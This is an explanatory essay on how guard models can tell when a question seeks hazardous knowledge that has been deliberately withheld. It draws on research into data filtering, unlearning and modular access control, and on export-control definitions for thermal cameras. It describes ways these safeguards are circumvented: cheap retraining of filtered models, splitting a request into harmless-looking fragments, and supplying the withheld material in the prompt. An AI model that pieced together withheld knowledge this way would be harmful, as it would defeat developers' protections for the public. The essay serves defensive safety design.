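# Deciding when a question seeks hazardous knowledge that has been deliberately withheld

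## What is withheld and what the guard has to decide

Some developers of large language models deliberately withhold hazardous knowledge from ordinary users, either by removing it from the model or by restricting access to it. Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so developers can seldom block a whole subject. A separate model called a guard routinely enforces these limits by labelling a question, an answer or a whole conversation as allowed or not. For each question, the guard has to decide whether a full answer would reveal something the developer has withheld.

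Thermal-imaging cameras build a picture from the heat that objects give off. Firefighters use them to find people in smoke, and soldiers use them to aim at night. The United States controls the export of many of these cameras, along with the information needed to make them. Suppose a developer has withheld the manufacturing process for the camera's detector. If a user asks for that process by name, the guard's decision is easy. Another user asks on Monday about a thin coating, on Tuesday about how long to bake a chip, and on Thursday about testing a finished batch. An engineering teacher would answer all of these questions without hesitation, but each answer may be a fragment, meaning a piece of withheld knowledge that is harmless alone and contributes to something hazardous when combined.

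Many guards are classifiers that give a score without reasons. A reasoning guard works through a written policy before it gives a label, so it can apply the kind of criteria that lawyers and licensing officers use, if the policy includes them. Which questions those criteria must catch depends on how the developer withheld the knowledge and how much of it can be recovered.

### How developers withhold knowledge

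The most direct way to withhold knowledge is to filter the training data. A language model learns by predicting text, so if a developer removes the documents on a subject, the model has little to learn that subject from. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text related to biological threats. The team drew a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and flagged any document that contained two or more of the terms. They then used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) from scratch, one on all the data and the others on filtered text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the main corpus.

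The filtered models scored at chance on dual-use biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. To test their resistance to tampering, the team trained them further on some 300 million tokens (roughly, words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. They were more than ten times as resistant as models whose safeguards were added after training.

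Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a page about something else can contain one unwanted sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They labelled each token, then either left the medical ones out of the learning signal or replaced them with a blank. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about one-thirtieth to match a document-filtered model.

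A gap in a model's training data lasts only until someone fills it, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much that takes in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They retrained ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out progressively larger sets of viral proteins, from only those of human-infecting viruses to all viral proteins and their close relatives. As intended, the filtering mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 in rank correlation with laboratory measurements, while those of models trained without any viral proteins improved by 0.071. On other proteins, the improvements were almost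 equal, at 0.232 and 0.231 respectively. Each setting had only one training run, which weakens comparisons between sizes.

Then the team trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored the lost performance for less than 80 dollars of computing, even at the largest size. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the tampering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost under 100 dollars for someone who already had the text. That text is harder to obtain than the protein data, most of which is public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than 200,000 dollars to make.

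Unlearning starts later, from a finished model, and alters its parameters until the model stops producing the unwanted knowledge. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal signals on the target subject towards a random direction and holds its signals on other subjects in place. RMU adds little protection against relearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a model of about 1 billion parameters needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering and RMU. Suppressing the subject during training worked better. After every fifty ordinary steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents, which raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens. That is still only about a ten-thousandth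 of the text the model had trained on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also showed in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* that indirect questions, which reach a fact through several linked steps, can still draw out unlearned facts.

Filtering and unlearning each produce a single model that lacks the withheld knowledge for every user, so a developer who wants to serve verified researchers as well as the public has to keep at least two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called GRAM that avoids this by confining sensitive knowledge to removable modules. GRAM has a large shared core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Every batch of training text carries a subject label. Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared core only some of the time (half the time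 in the main experiment). The specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and switching the module off removes it. With four modules, a single training run gives sixteen possible combinations of modules switched on or off.

Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training that would have bought the same performance, so that 1 means full knowledge. The plainest figures come from a smaller trial on children's stories sorted by topic:

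| Method | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained on a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, one training run | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five training runs | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because a small model can learn most of what it needs to write a story about aliens from stories about other things. The gap on the sensitive subjects widened as the models got larger.

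Labels are a weak point here because someone must first recognise the sensitive text. When the team labelled only half of the training data, the filtered model still scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, while GRAM scored 0.60. They tentatively suggest that a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs similar unlabelled text. They concede that clean separation may be impossible where an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Thermal cameras plainly have this overlap, since a firefighter's camera and a weapon sight use largely the same optics.

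A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and restrict who gets it. Usually the developer keeps the full model on its own servers, screens questions and answers, and gives verified users more access through a trusted-access programme. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) describes a way to build the restriction into the model itself. A secret key rearranges about 5% of the parameters, and only the rearranged model has the private knowledge. In a test with a 180-million-parameter model, the unlocked version recalled all 400 invented biographies and the public version recalled none. This is encouraging, but 400 invented biographies are very different from an engineering discipline. Where the full model sits behind an ordinary service, access to the knowledge depends in practice on the guard, and one wrong label can give away the complete answer.

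### Why removal leaves work for the guard

A model still needs a guard after hazardous knowledge has been removed, because it can use that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool that fetches the right page would have the same effect. Circuit-breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal signals on a subject, stopped the models from using the supplied text, but it failed once an attacker could also retrain the model.

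The same paper raises a fair objection to its own concern: a person who can search for the page can also read it, so the model adds little. This objection holds when the whole answer is on one page, but it is weaker when the user brings twelve pages and wants the model to work out what they imply together.

Why even perfect removal leaves this route open is the subject of *UnUnlearning*, by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024). They divide knowledge into axioms and the theorems that people build from them. In their example a cat is a thing with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who deletes "tiger" has to leave "big" and "striped" in place, or the model can no longer reason about zebras. A user then needs only to describe a big striped cat. In symbols, let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning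 and X the forbidden material; for a suitable prompt,

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X).

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to screen questions and answers no matter how good they get at removing knowledge from models. In the camera example, too, a developer can delete knowledge of the detector's manufacturing process but has to keep what the model knows about coating, baking and testing, because students and makers of very different chips need it.

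It is less settled how far a model can fill the gap by inference alone. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave an early reason for concern by showing that a model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones could name the city as Paris. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested a harmless version of the problem. They made three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 classic algorithms, then gave them programming tasks that called for those algorithms. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. With step-by-step hints in plain words, the two models that reason before answering went from solving about a third of the tasks to nearly three quarters, and each recovered every algorithm at least once.

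Those are small models by current standards, so the nine failures are poor evidence about what a frontier model could rebuild. The effect of the hints is more useful, because hints appear in the conversation, where a guard can see them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) also found a large advantage from supplied text when three large models answered without any written reasoning. With the facts in the prompt, the models followed chains of up to three links at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they succeeded 37% to 64% of the time on two links and at most 12% on four or more. A model allowed to reason at length would probably do better from memory.

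Some gaps left by withheld training data do persist. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some viral families, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families, with little general effect on the rest. They infer that their models depended on data about each family and did not readily generalise from related families. A specialised protein model has far less general knowledge to reason from than a chatbot, so this is only weak evidence that a chatbot's gaps will persist. The guard therefore needs more than the question to judge by, including the documents the user has pasted in, anything a search tool has fetched and, where possible, the draft answer.

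### Topic, intent and content

Two easier questions tend to take the place of the one that the guard has to answer. One asks whether the topic is sensitive, the other whether the user is malicious. Neither settles whether this particular answer would supply the withheld thing. With the detector's manufacturing process as the withheld knowledge, a few requests about the camera pull them apart:

| Request | Sensitive topic? | Malicious user? | Would the answer supply withheld knowledge? |
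|---|---|---|---|
| A fire instructor asks why a thermal camera cannot see through a window | Yes | No | No |
| An honest engineer asks for the complete detector process | Yes | No | Yes |
| A man asks how to hide a shop-bought thermal camera and watch his neighbour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone pastes a column of oven readings, without context, and asks for the missing one | No | Unknown | Yes, if the readings come from the detector process |

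Topic is the easiest of these to detect, and *Deep Ignorance* gives an idea of how often filtering by topic catches harmless text. In the last stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. When a classifier checked the documents the list had caught, the share removed fell to 4.96%, so the classifier found almost half of them acceptable. Losing harmless documents is tolerable in a training corpus, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too many. A guard that filters the same way turns away the fire instructor, yet lets the oven readings through because they don't mention a camera.

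The user's intent also fails as a test, because it doesn't change what the answer contains. An honest engineer's copy of the detector process is as complete as a smuggler's, and it can be passed on. The guard can't verify intent either, since it has only the text and anyone can type that they work for a camera maker. Motive and identity do matter to other decisions. The man with the hidden camera should be refused under a rule about stalking, and the engineer may qualify for trusted access. But if a guard treats friendliness as evidence about what the answer contains, it will release the withheld process to anyone who asks politely.

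The guard must still compare the answer with a description of what the developer has withheld, which is harder. It has to determine what the answer adds to the material the user already holds, and with fragments the addition may be tiny. Shumailov and colleagues ask who is responsible for a malicious discovery when the attacker lacked only one small, benign axiom. They leave the question open, but a guard must still label the request for the last oven reading one way or the other. They also note that a model's refusal can show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

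### Why export control is a useful comparison

The experiments on removal give little help with this comparison, because none of them required drawing a boundary within a subject. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, Roland and colleagues removed whole fields, and Maiwald and colleagues followed biologists' existing classification of viruses. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments need a precise boundary and that drawing one usually leaves grey areas people can exploit. They say they set this problem aside by using an existing test as their target.

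Export-control officials have been drawing such boundaries for decades. In the United States, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use ones. Both control hardware and also technical data, which is the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a controlled item. An official may therefore have to decide whether a drawing of a camera housing reveals anything about the detector inside it. Both exempt information that is already public, and there is a procedure for deciding which regulations apply to a disputed item. But export control governs transfers to foreign persons, so an American engineer can usually receive the same drawing without a licence. An exporter who does need a licence knows who the recipient is and can wait weeks for the decision.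 A guard has to decide within seconds, whoever is asking, mostly without knowing who or where they are, and the same person may return a minute later with the next question.

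## Writing down which knowledge is controlled

Export control starts from a broad worry, such as enemy soldiers being able to see in the dark. That worry is too vague to check a technical drawing against, so officials write list entries, each describing one controlled item or body of knowledge with its limits and exceptions. A guard needs a similar description. If it is told only to protect "dangerous knowledge about thermal cameras", it can do little more than judge a question by its topic.

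The ITAR's list is the US Munitions List, and the EAR's is the Commerce Control List. A munitions category usually lists finished products first, then major systems and parts, then the technical data directly related to them, according to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Commerce list has ten numbered categories, each with five lettered groups. Equipment is in group A and technology in group E, so the thermal camera is listed at 6A003 and the know-how for producing it at 6E002.

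### The entry for a thermal camera

In the eCFR's current text of the Commerce Control List, which entry covers the camera depends on its detector. Entry 6A003.b.4.b covers imaging cameras that contain a two-dimensional array of microbolometers responding to wavelengths from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. A microbolometer is a tiny element that warms up as it absorbs infrared light and converts the temperature change into a signal. People, engines and buildings all radiate strongly in that band, so without exceptions the entry would cover both firefighters' and soldiers' cameras.

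The simplest exception is for cameras with a maximum frame rate of 9 hertz, or nine pictures a second. That is fast enough to find a draughty window frame, but it gives a jerky view of anything that moves. Another exception is for some cameras with coarse vision, which the entry measures by the angle that each detector element takes in:

angle per element = field of view ÷ number of elements

The camera's field of view, divided by the number of elements across, must be at least 2 milliradians. A camera with 320 elements across and a 24-degree lens (0.419 radians) comes to 1.3 milliradians, which is too fine, but a 45-degree lens brings it to 2.5, which meets the condition. The camera must also have a fixed lens, lack a certain kind of eyepiece display, and either produce no viewable image or serve a single kind of use that the owner can't alter. A further exception covers driving aids for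 ordinary cars, provided the camera stops working when removed from the car.

A camera needs a licence for more destinations if it runs above 60 hertz or has more than 111,000 detector elements. A 320 by 240 array has 76,800 elements, which is under the limit, and a 640 by 480 array has 307,200, which is over it.

A camera that falls outside this entry is still controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that administers the EAR, puts cameras of 9 hertz or less in a less strict entry, 6A993.a. The detector has its own entry, 6A002.a.3.f, with no frame-rate limit. A manufacturer may therefore be able to export a slow camera fairly easily but still need a licence to export the same detector by itself.

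### Technical data, technology and the "required" test

The ITAR definition in the eCFR's *Technical data* covers the information someone needs to design, make, assemble, operate, test, repair, maintain or modify a military item, including blueprints, photographs and written instructions. It also covers classified information about those items, information under an invention secrecy order, and directly related software.

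The same definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities. It also excludes information in the public domain, basic marketing information about what an item does or is for, and general descriptions of a system. Because these exclusions are part of the definition, a lecture explaining infrared light isn't technical data, and the lecturer doesn't need an exemption.

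For dual-use items, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including a table, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. But "necessary" is very broad. It could include the forklift instructions at a camera factory, because the factory can't run without them.

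A separate rule, the General Technology Note, therefore controls only technology that is "required" for a listed item. "Required" means only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for bringing the item up to, or beyond, the performance, characteristics or functions that the entry controls. The Bureau gives the example of an imaginary product X that is controlled only if it operates at 400 megahertz or above. With production methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that reaches 399 megahertz. Adding methods D and E brings it to 400 or above, so only D and E are "required".

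The word "peculiarly" narrows what counts as "required". The factory presumably could not make product X at all without method A, so if "required" meant "impossible without", A would count, and so would the electricity supply. A does not count because it takes the manufacturer no further than the uncontrolled product. A method counts if it brings the product up to the controlled level, even if it also has uncontrolled uses. The definition allows different products to share required technology, so D still counts if the makers of ordinary radios use it every day.

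The EAR do not separately define "peculiarly responsible". The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2015 draft of *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* included a definition, but the list of new definitions in the Bureau's 2016 final rule includes "required" and omits "peculiarly responsible". The closest explanation is a note elsewhere in the EAR about garage-door openers. Someone could use one to send a signal to an explosive charge, but it isn't "specially designed" for that because it lacks the properties that distinguish real firing equipment. Equipment with those properties has what the Bureau calls a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function.

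The test is only as narrow as the outcome specified in the entry. One entry covers aircraft specially designed for military use and gives no performance figure, so any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military counts as required, "regardless of significance". A guard's policy that protects "advanced thermal imaging" would have the same weakness, since almost any improvement to a camera makes it more advanced.

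The thermal camera has two control thresholds, one for the detector and one for the frame rate. For the detector, the required know-how is whatever yields a working microbolometer array. Under the General Technology Note, technology required for a controlled product stays controlled even when it also applies to a less strictly controlled one. A user who wants the detector process "only for a 9 hertz camera" is therefore still asking for controlled technology. For the frame rate, the required know-how is whatever lets a camera with this detector run faster than 9 hertz. That may be just a software change, and entry 6D003.c covers programs designed to remove a frame-rate restriction from these cameras.

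Whether knowledge is controlled also depends on the activity it is for. The two main technology entries for the camera are 6E001, for development, and 6E002, for production, and neither covers instructions for operating it. Operating instructions for a military thermal sight would be covered, however, because the ITAR definition includes operation and repair.

### The order of review and "specially designed"

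An exporter with a new device has to check the munitions list before the Commerce list. Under section 120.11 of the ITAR (eCFR), the exporter uses the device's general characteristics to find the right munitions category, then tries to match its particular characteristics and functions to an entry. Some entries name an item, while others cover anything "specially designed" for a listed item. If both kinds fit, the entry that names the item prevails. If nothing on the munitions list fits, the exporter goes through the Commerce list. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry there is classified as EAR99. Such items seldom need a licence unless the buyer, the use or the destination is a problem.

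This order stops a broad phrase from overriding a carefully drafted entry. If a guard's policy has a detailed entry on thermal detectors and a general clause about military sensors, the guard should apply the detailed entry first, or its exceptions will never apply. Under Section 120.11, a military item also normally remains controlled after someone builds it into an uncontrolled product. By the same reasoning, the detector process remains withheld when a user asks for it as a chapter in a history of photography.

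Catch-all controls would be unworkable without exceptions, so the definition in the eCFR's *Specially designed* has two halves, which exporters and officials informally call "catch" and "release". The catch covers an item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a military item, which on its own would include every screw in a thermal weapon sight. The release excludes screws, washers, springs, wire and similar hardware, whatever their shape. It excludes a part that has an equivalent form to one already in production for an unlisted product and does the same job equally well. It also excludes general-purpose parts and parts developed for both listed and unlisted products.

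For those last two releases, the exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts, so it can't invent a civilian history for the part once a licensing officer asks about it. Without these documents, the part remains controlled.

The Commerce list uses the phrase "specially designed" to control some thermal camera read-out circuits and to exempt others. A read-out circuit is the chip beneath the detector that collects the signal from each element. Entry 6A002.f covers read-out circuits "specially designed" for the listed detector arrays, and a note to the entry exempts those "specially designed" for civil cars.

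A guard can use the same sequence, a broad first pass followed by written releases, but the releases need care because they apply to parts, not technology. A part may be released from control because an ordinary product uses an equivalent one. The General Technology Note makes clear that technology gets no such release. If a developer copied the rule for parts into a guard's policy, the guard would disclose the process for making the detector because slow, easily exported cameras contain the same detector.

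### Sorting what people say about the camera

Strictly, the exclusions for taught principles and general descriptions belong to the ITAR. Under the EAR the same statements usually fall outside control because they aren't peculiarly responsible for anything. For a guard the two routes lead to much the same sorting:

| Statement or request | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warm objects give off infrared light, and hotter ones give off more | General principle | Schools teach it |
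| The camera helps fire crews find people in smoke | Description | It gives the camera's purpose |
| The camera has a lens, a detector, a read-out chip and a screen | Description | It names the main parts of the system |
| The camera takes 30 pictures a second with 76,800 elements | Description | It places the camera above the threshold without helping anyone to reach it |
| How to seal the housing against water | Necessary, but not "required" | Slow cameras need the same seal, and it does nothing for the detector or the frame rate |
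| The layers, temperatures and times that yield a working detector array | "Required" know-how | It produces the controlled detector |
| How to remove a 9 hertz limit from the camera's software | "Required" know-how | It takes the camera over the line |

The housing seal's design belongs to what is probably the largest group of knowledge in any real factory, and a guard that sorts knowledge only into "principle" and "secret" has no category for it. The design is too specific to be a principle, and may be a detailed engineering drawing that no rival has seen. It still falls outside the entry, because a perfect copy would bring nobody closer to the controlled performance. The company may well want to keep the drawing confidential as a trade secret.

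Questions in a real conversation can fall in different rows. Suppose a student asks why the detector sits in a vacuum. The answer is that air would carry heat away from the elements, which is ordinary physics. If the student asks which part of the package holds the vacuum, the answer is a description. If the student then asks how a factory seals thousands of detectors so that the vacuum lasts for years, a full answer would be production know-how, and probably "required". Keywords are a poor guide to the right row, because "detector" and "vacuum" could appear in all three questions. Length and precision are poor guides too, since the drawing of the housing runs to several pages and the decisive oven temperature is a single number.

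### An entry that a guard can apply

Three criteria carry over from these definitions. The entry should name the controlled outcome, control the information peculiarly responsible for that outcome, and include its own exclusions. For the camera it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Controlled outcome | Making a two-dimensional microbolometer array that responds between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, or running a camera with such an array above 9 hertz |
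| Covered | Designs, process steps, settings, measurements or corrections that take someone from failing to reach the outcome to reaching it |
| Not covered | Commonly taught science and engineering; the camera's purpose; its main parts; its performance figures; work on housings, screens and other parts that contributes nothing peculiar to the outcome |
| No ground for release | The user wants covered information for a slower camera or another harmless product |

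The outcome should be something an engineer could test, ideally a number such as a frame rate. Where no number is suitable, the developer can name an achievement, such as a working detector array, and ask whether the answer supplies what someone who had failed to build one was missing.

The entry does not mention the user's motives. Export control classifies items in a similar way. In an earlier text of the ITAR, the State Department said that an article's intended military or civilian use after export is not, by itself, a factor in whether the rules cover it. Officials do consider the buyer when they decide on a licence, and a separate EAR rule requires a licence for cameras going to certain military users. A guard can likewise decide first whether the knowledge is controlled, and then consider the user.

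Some wording will remain unclear however carefully it is drafted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security partly addresses this with its *Interpretations*, which clarify entries whose scope isn't clear from the list. A developer could likewise attach decided cases to each entry, including the three vacuum questions, so that the guard can compare new questions with them.

The "covered" line is harder to apply than the Bureau's example suggests, because readers of the example already know that D and E make the difference. A guard has to recognise the equivalent steps in a user's question, and it may be unable to identify them if the developer built it from a model that lacks information about the detector process. Someone who knows the process then has to write down the decisive steps for the guard, which creates a document that would be useful to a smuggler.

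### Tiers for pathogen data and an entry for AI software

Biosecurity researchers have begun to draft similar definitions for the data that train AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, defined by what a model could learn from the data. The vast majority of biological data would fall into BDL-0 and remain unrestricted. BDL-1 covers data that would teach a model general patterns in a broad class of viruses, and BDL-4 covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Access gets harder at each level, with managed access at BDL-1, accredited identity at BDL-2, approval of the particular use at BDL-3 and screening in advance at BDL-4.

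Like a good list entry, each tier starts from an outcome, and anything that no tier describes is unrestricted by default. In an emergency, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. However, the tiers have no test as narrow as "required". They cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn certain properties, a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues themselves criticise as vague when US research policy uses it. The tiers are not yet finished entries. The team presents them as hypotheses for testing and wants an expert board to turn them into objective rules that specify viral families, types of data and quantities.

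They also rest on the assumption that data mainly enable capabilities close to the information they contain. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two large biological models that did worse on viral tasks when their developers left out viral data. The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, in which models lost ability mainly on the missing viral families, also support this assumption. But some models predict how well viruses will fare from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements on which the higher tiers concentrate. If models can gain higher-tier abilities from lower-tier data, the boundaries will need redrawing. A guard's list has the same weakness, because a capable model may work out a listed step from unlisted ones.

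An AI entry on the Commerce list is at the opposite extreme. Since January 2020 the list has described software specially designed to train a deep neural network to analyse geospatial imagery. The software must do four things: provide a graphical interface for marking objects; even out the samples' scale, colour and rotation; train the network on those samples; and detect objects by matching rotational patterns. Almost anyone can tell whether a program qualifies, but a programmer could escape the entry by leaving out the graphical interface, no matter how capable the program was. Commerce placed the software in a temporary class and set a date, eventually extended to 6 January 2023, on which it would drop to EAR99 unless officials reclassified it or renewed the listing. A similar expiry date would suit a guard's more speculative entries.

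### What a precise list gives away

A precise public list can guide the people it is meant to stop. A smuggler learns from the camera entries that frame rate matters and exactly where the limit is. The software entry is more revealing, because it implies that some slow cameras could run faster with different software. This hardly matters for cameras, since manufacturers already know it and the entries contain no instructions. It matters more in a field where few people know which step most attempts fail at. Naming that step could help an attacker more than many of the answers the guard blocks.

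Vagueness also causes problems. If the policy describes the controlled knowledge only as "sensitive thermal-imaging information", a cautious guard will turn away the fire instructor, who can't cite any specific wording to contest the refusal. Bloomfield and colleagues argue for rules that leave little room for local, subjective decisions, so that similar cases are treated alike. They also argue for a route of appeal, which is of little use without a definite rule to appeal to. The State Department (2015) had a similar aim in proposing to describe its fire-control and imaging items more accurately and so draw a "bright line" between the two US lists. The department's resulting rule, *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, took effect on 31 December 2016.

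Precise entries also let people show that a control is out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) revised the licensing of thermal cameras with microbolometer arrays, which it described by the same band of 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres that the list uses today. Its *2012 Night Vision Assessment* (2012) examined how export controls were affecting such equipment. By 2024, the Bureau had concluded that foreign firms, including Chinese ones, were making the cameras and selling them widely, and that the controls were hurting US exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports* (2024).

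The Bureau of Industry and Security then revised the requirements to reflect this global availability. It eased sales to military users in a group of friendly countries but kept a licence requirement on the detector arrays. The same rule added a control on very fast cameras, with a threshold of 13.43 gigapixels per second at 205,000 frames per second. A competitor can check a numerical threshold against a product catalogue, which would be impossible with a ban on "advanced cameras".

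There is therefore a strong case for publishing the outcome, the thresholds and the exclusions, while keeping the experts' notes on which steps are decisive secret. A developer can do this by publishing the entry and giving the notes only to the guard, provided the notes identify instances of the published outcome and never add a new outcome. Some users will still be refused without seeing the exact reason, so someone with access to the notes has to be able to check the refusal for them.

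## Checking whether the answer is already public

An exporter whose drawing matches an entry on an export control list doesn't need a licence to send it abroad if the same drawing is in a library book, because the public-domain exemption applies.

A developer can't copy this exemption unchanged into a guard's policy. Most training text comes from the open web, so a developer who filters it is mostly removing pages that anyone could have read. If the guard allowed every answer that was already public, it would let through most of what the developer removed. The exemption is still useful because officials and judges have had to decide what "public" means when information leaks, when someone turns it into a machine-ready file, or when a scientist claims that a new paper only repeats old methods.

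### What counts as public

The ITAR definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain*, covers published information available through any of eight routes. Several date from the age of print, such as newsstands, subscriptions open to anyone, second-class post and public libraries. Patents also count, as does unlimited distribution at an open conference in the United States. The other two routes are public release in any form, if the responsible government department has first approved it, and university research.

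Websites are not on the list. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts posting on a site without access controls as a way to make information public, but that is one university's reading, and a company with drawings of a military thermal sight would be unwise to rely on it.

The EAR definition is simpler. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology as "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include an open website, a library, a subscription that anyone can buy, and a manuscript sent to a journal's editors in the hope of publication. Nobody has to approve the release. An expensive handbook qualifies if anyone may buy it, but a factory manual that a camera maker gives only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement doesn't, however many customers have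 it.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (European Commission, 2025) updated the EU's dual-use list, which implements what EU members have agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that draw up common control lists. Both the EU and Wassenaar lists exempt technology "in the public domain", which again means available without restrictions, other than copyright, on passing it on. They also exempt "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

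### Research meant for publication

Both sets of US rules exempt "fundamental research", which can qualify before anyone outside the laboratory has seen it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines the EAR version as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. The work can qualify even if no journal accepts it, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

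Suppose a university group finds a better coating process for microbolometers and plans to publish it. The process is outside the EAR from the start. If the group later agrees with a camera maker to keep the results secret, the process comes under the EAR, even though the process itself hasn't changed. A sponsor may still check the draft for secrets it supplied, or briefly delay publication for a patent, without bringing the process under the EAR. If all the restrictions lapse, the results are exempt again. The exemption covers only the results of the research, not controlled technology that a company lends to the researchers for the project.

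The ITAR version is limited to accredited universities in the United States, but both US versions include applied research. The European version excludes it and covers only work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The coating group's work probably wouldn't qualify, since a better detector is a practical aim.

| Rules | What counts as public | Research exemption | Does an unauthorised release count? |
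|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR | Listed routes such as bookshops, libraries and patents; release in any form with government approval | Basic and applied research at accredited US universities | Disputed |
| EAR | Anything available without restrictions on passing it on, including on open websites | Basic and applied research that the researchers are free to publish | The wording sets no condition about who released it |
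| EU and Wassenaar lists | Anything available without restrictions on passing it on | Basic research without a specific practical aim | The wording sets no condition about who released it |

A guard does better to check whether anyone has published the answer yet than to rely on the research exemption. The exemption depends on the researchers' plans and contracts, which a guard can't see. It exists to protect the freedom to publish, so the results it covers may still be harmful or hard to find.

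### Leaks and the 2015 proposal

If an employee posts a factory's detector process on an open website without permission, the process becomes public under the wording of the EAR and the EU list, even though the employee may have broken several laws. The ITAR are less clear because their provision on public release in any form requires approval, but their provisions on bookshops and libraries don't mention it.

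In *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the U.S. Department of State proposed that technical data would stay out of the public domain unless an authorised body had approved its release, so leaked data would remain controlled. That body could be the department itself, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, or another government contracting office or official with the authority to approve release. Someone who passed on leaked data would break the rules only if they knew that nobody had authorised the original release, but the government could inform them of this by sending a notice.

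The department called the approval requirement "not new" and said its text stated an existing duty more plainly. Firearms groups and civil-liberties advocates objected that the requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which American courts seldom allow. It was also difficult in practice, because a reader can rarely tell whether an official approved a web page. The condition about knowledge protected people who innocently shared such a page, but it didn't help an author who wanted to publish something new and wasn't sure whether it was technical data.

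The State Department never put the approval requirement into the regulations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued revised definitions in 2016, it reported that the State Department expected to address the public domain in a separate proposal. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (U.S. Department of State, 2022) reorganised the ITAR definitions and gave the public-domain section its present number. In February 2026 the paragraph where the approval requirement would have gone was still marked "Reserved". The 2015 draft had also named open websites as a way of making information public, so its failure also left unsettled whether posting information on one puts it in the public domain.

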